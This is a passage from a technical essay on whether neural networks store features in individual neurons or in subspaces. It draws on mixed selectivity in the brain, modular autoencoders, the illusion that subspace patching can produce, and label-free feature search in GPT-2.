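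Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. They fall into separate groups, each tracking the sum with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Many respond to both numbers being added, so they look mixed if the factors are the starting month and the number of months to add, but well organised if the factors are the remainders of the sum. Here the subspaces line up with groups of neurons, so it isn't always necessary to choose between neurons and subspaces.

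### Mixed neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists encountered the same problem earlier. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions, respond to combinations of factors, a property called mixed selectivity. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) argued that this mixing is useful.

Suppose one neuron encodes bit a and another encodes bit b. No weighted sum of the two equals their XOR. If a third neuron encodes the product ab, a single later neuron can compute the XOR as a + b − 2ab. Non-linear mixing therefore lets simple readouts compute more functions.

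This is an argument against making every neuron modular, but it doesn't favour rotated codes, which mix factors only linearly. The product neuron wouldn't fit in a subspace for a alone or b alone, so it would have to go in the residual block.

Later recordings from monkeys suggest that the amount of mixing changes with experience. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that activity went from high-dimensional to low-dimensional as the animals learned a task, while single neurons went from random, non-linear mixing to more structured responses. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, some neurons responded only to numbers or only to the decision, and others to both. The decision occupied a small subspace that stayed the same across different numbers. A decoder could therefore read the decision from that subspace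 without knowing the numbers, which is what people want from a modular code, even though many of the neurons responded to both.

### Giving each factor a region in advance

Valenti and Bacciu (2022), in *Modular Representations for Weak Disentanglement*, use weak disentanglement, in which each factor gets its own region of the code with any number of dimensions. Their autoencoder gives every factor a block of eight coordinates. Within each block, training pushes the codes into clusters, one for each value of the factor, using 1,000 labelled images to determine where the clusters belong. A second network then learns edits, such as moving a shape left, that should change only one block.

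On the hardest version of dSprites they tried, 69% of the edits worked, compared with 49% for their earlier method, which needed 10,800 labels. They also report a DCI score of 0.97 on dSprites, but they converted each block into a factor value before scoring, so the score measures the converted values and is weak evidence about the blocks. A block could have the right clusters and still encode a second factor in a code's position within its cluster.

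An advantage of this design is that the position of each block is known in advance, so nobody has to search for it after training. Each factor can also be as complicated as eight dimensions allow. But the design needs a list of factors before training, which rules it out for a large language model.

### What a search can find

The best argument for subspaces is that rotating the code doesn't change whether they are modular. If a later layer can undo a rotation without extra computation, it seems odd to call one version of the code modular and the other entangled. But somebody has to find the subspaces, and a flexible search can find separation that the network doesn't use.

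Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way this happens. Suppose neuron 1 tracks a factor but has no effect on later layers, while neuron 2 can affect them but is always 0 in normal use. The two neurons are at (1, 0) on one input and (0, 0) on another. Copying only the activity along the diagonal between the two neurons from the first input to the second gives (0.5, 0.5). Neuron 2 is now active, so the output changes. This makes the diagonal appear to be where the network keeps the factor, even though the change came through a pathway that the network never used for it.

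Copying both neurons would have exposed the mistake, because neuron 2 would have stayed at 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to this pattern in the original experiments, where copying one misleading direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while copying the entire block of neurons increased it by 8%. It also cites a reply by Wu and colleagues, who dispute that such effects are illusions and argue that they can still be meaningful.

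Saha and colleagues tested whether the flexibility of the maps could create a double dissociation by itself. In the motion and colour networks, the average index was 0.26 for the real maps, 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers, and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. This is convincing evidence that flexibility alone isn't enough, but it doesn't completely rule out a milder version of the problem. Setting a block to zero can push a network into a state it never normally reaches, and accuracy may fall for that reason. Some of their linear maps for images also had condition numbers of around 10,000, so those maps may rely on directions in which the activity hardly varies.

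Searching for subspaces also requires specifying the functions of interest in advance. Saha and colleagues had to supply task answers, restyled photographs or matched sentences for every pair of functions. A person can start inspecting neurons without any of this, because a layer has a finite number of neurons but infinitely many possible subspaces. The need to specify functions in advance seems a serious disadvantage of subspaces for someone worried about a property of a model that nobody has thought to label.

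Engels and colleagues found their circles without labels, so the disadvantage isn't absolute. But they had to pick out the interpretable groups from about 1,000 in GPT-2, where their automatic ranking put the weekdays 9th and the months 28th. They were also unsure why they hadn't found more. There may be few such features, or the method may miss most of them.
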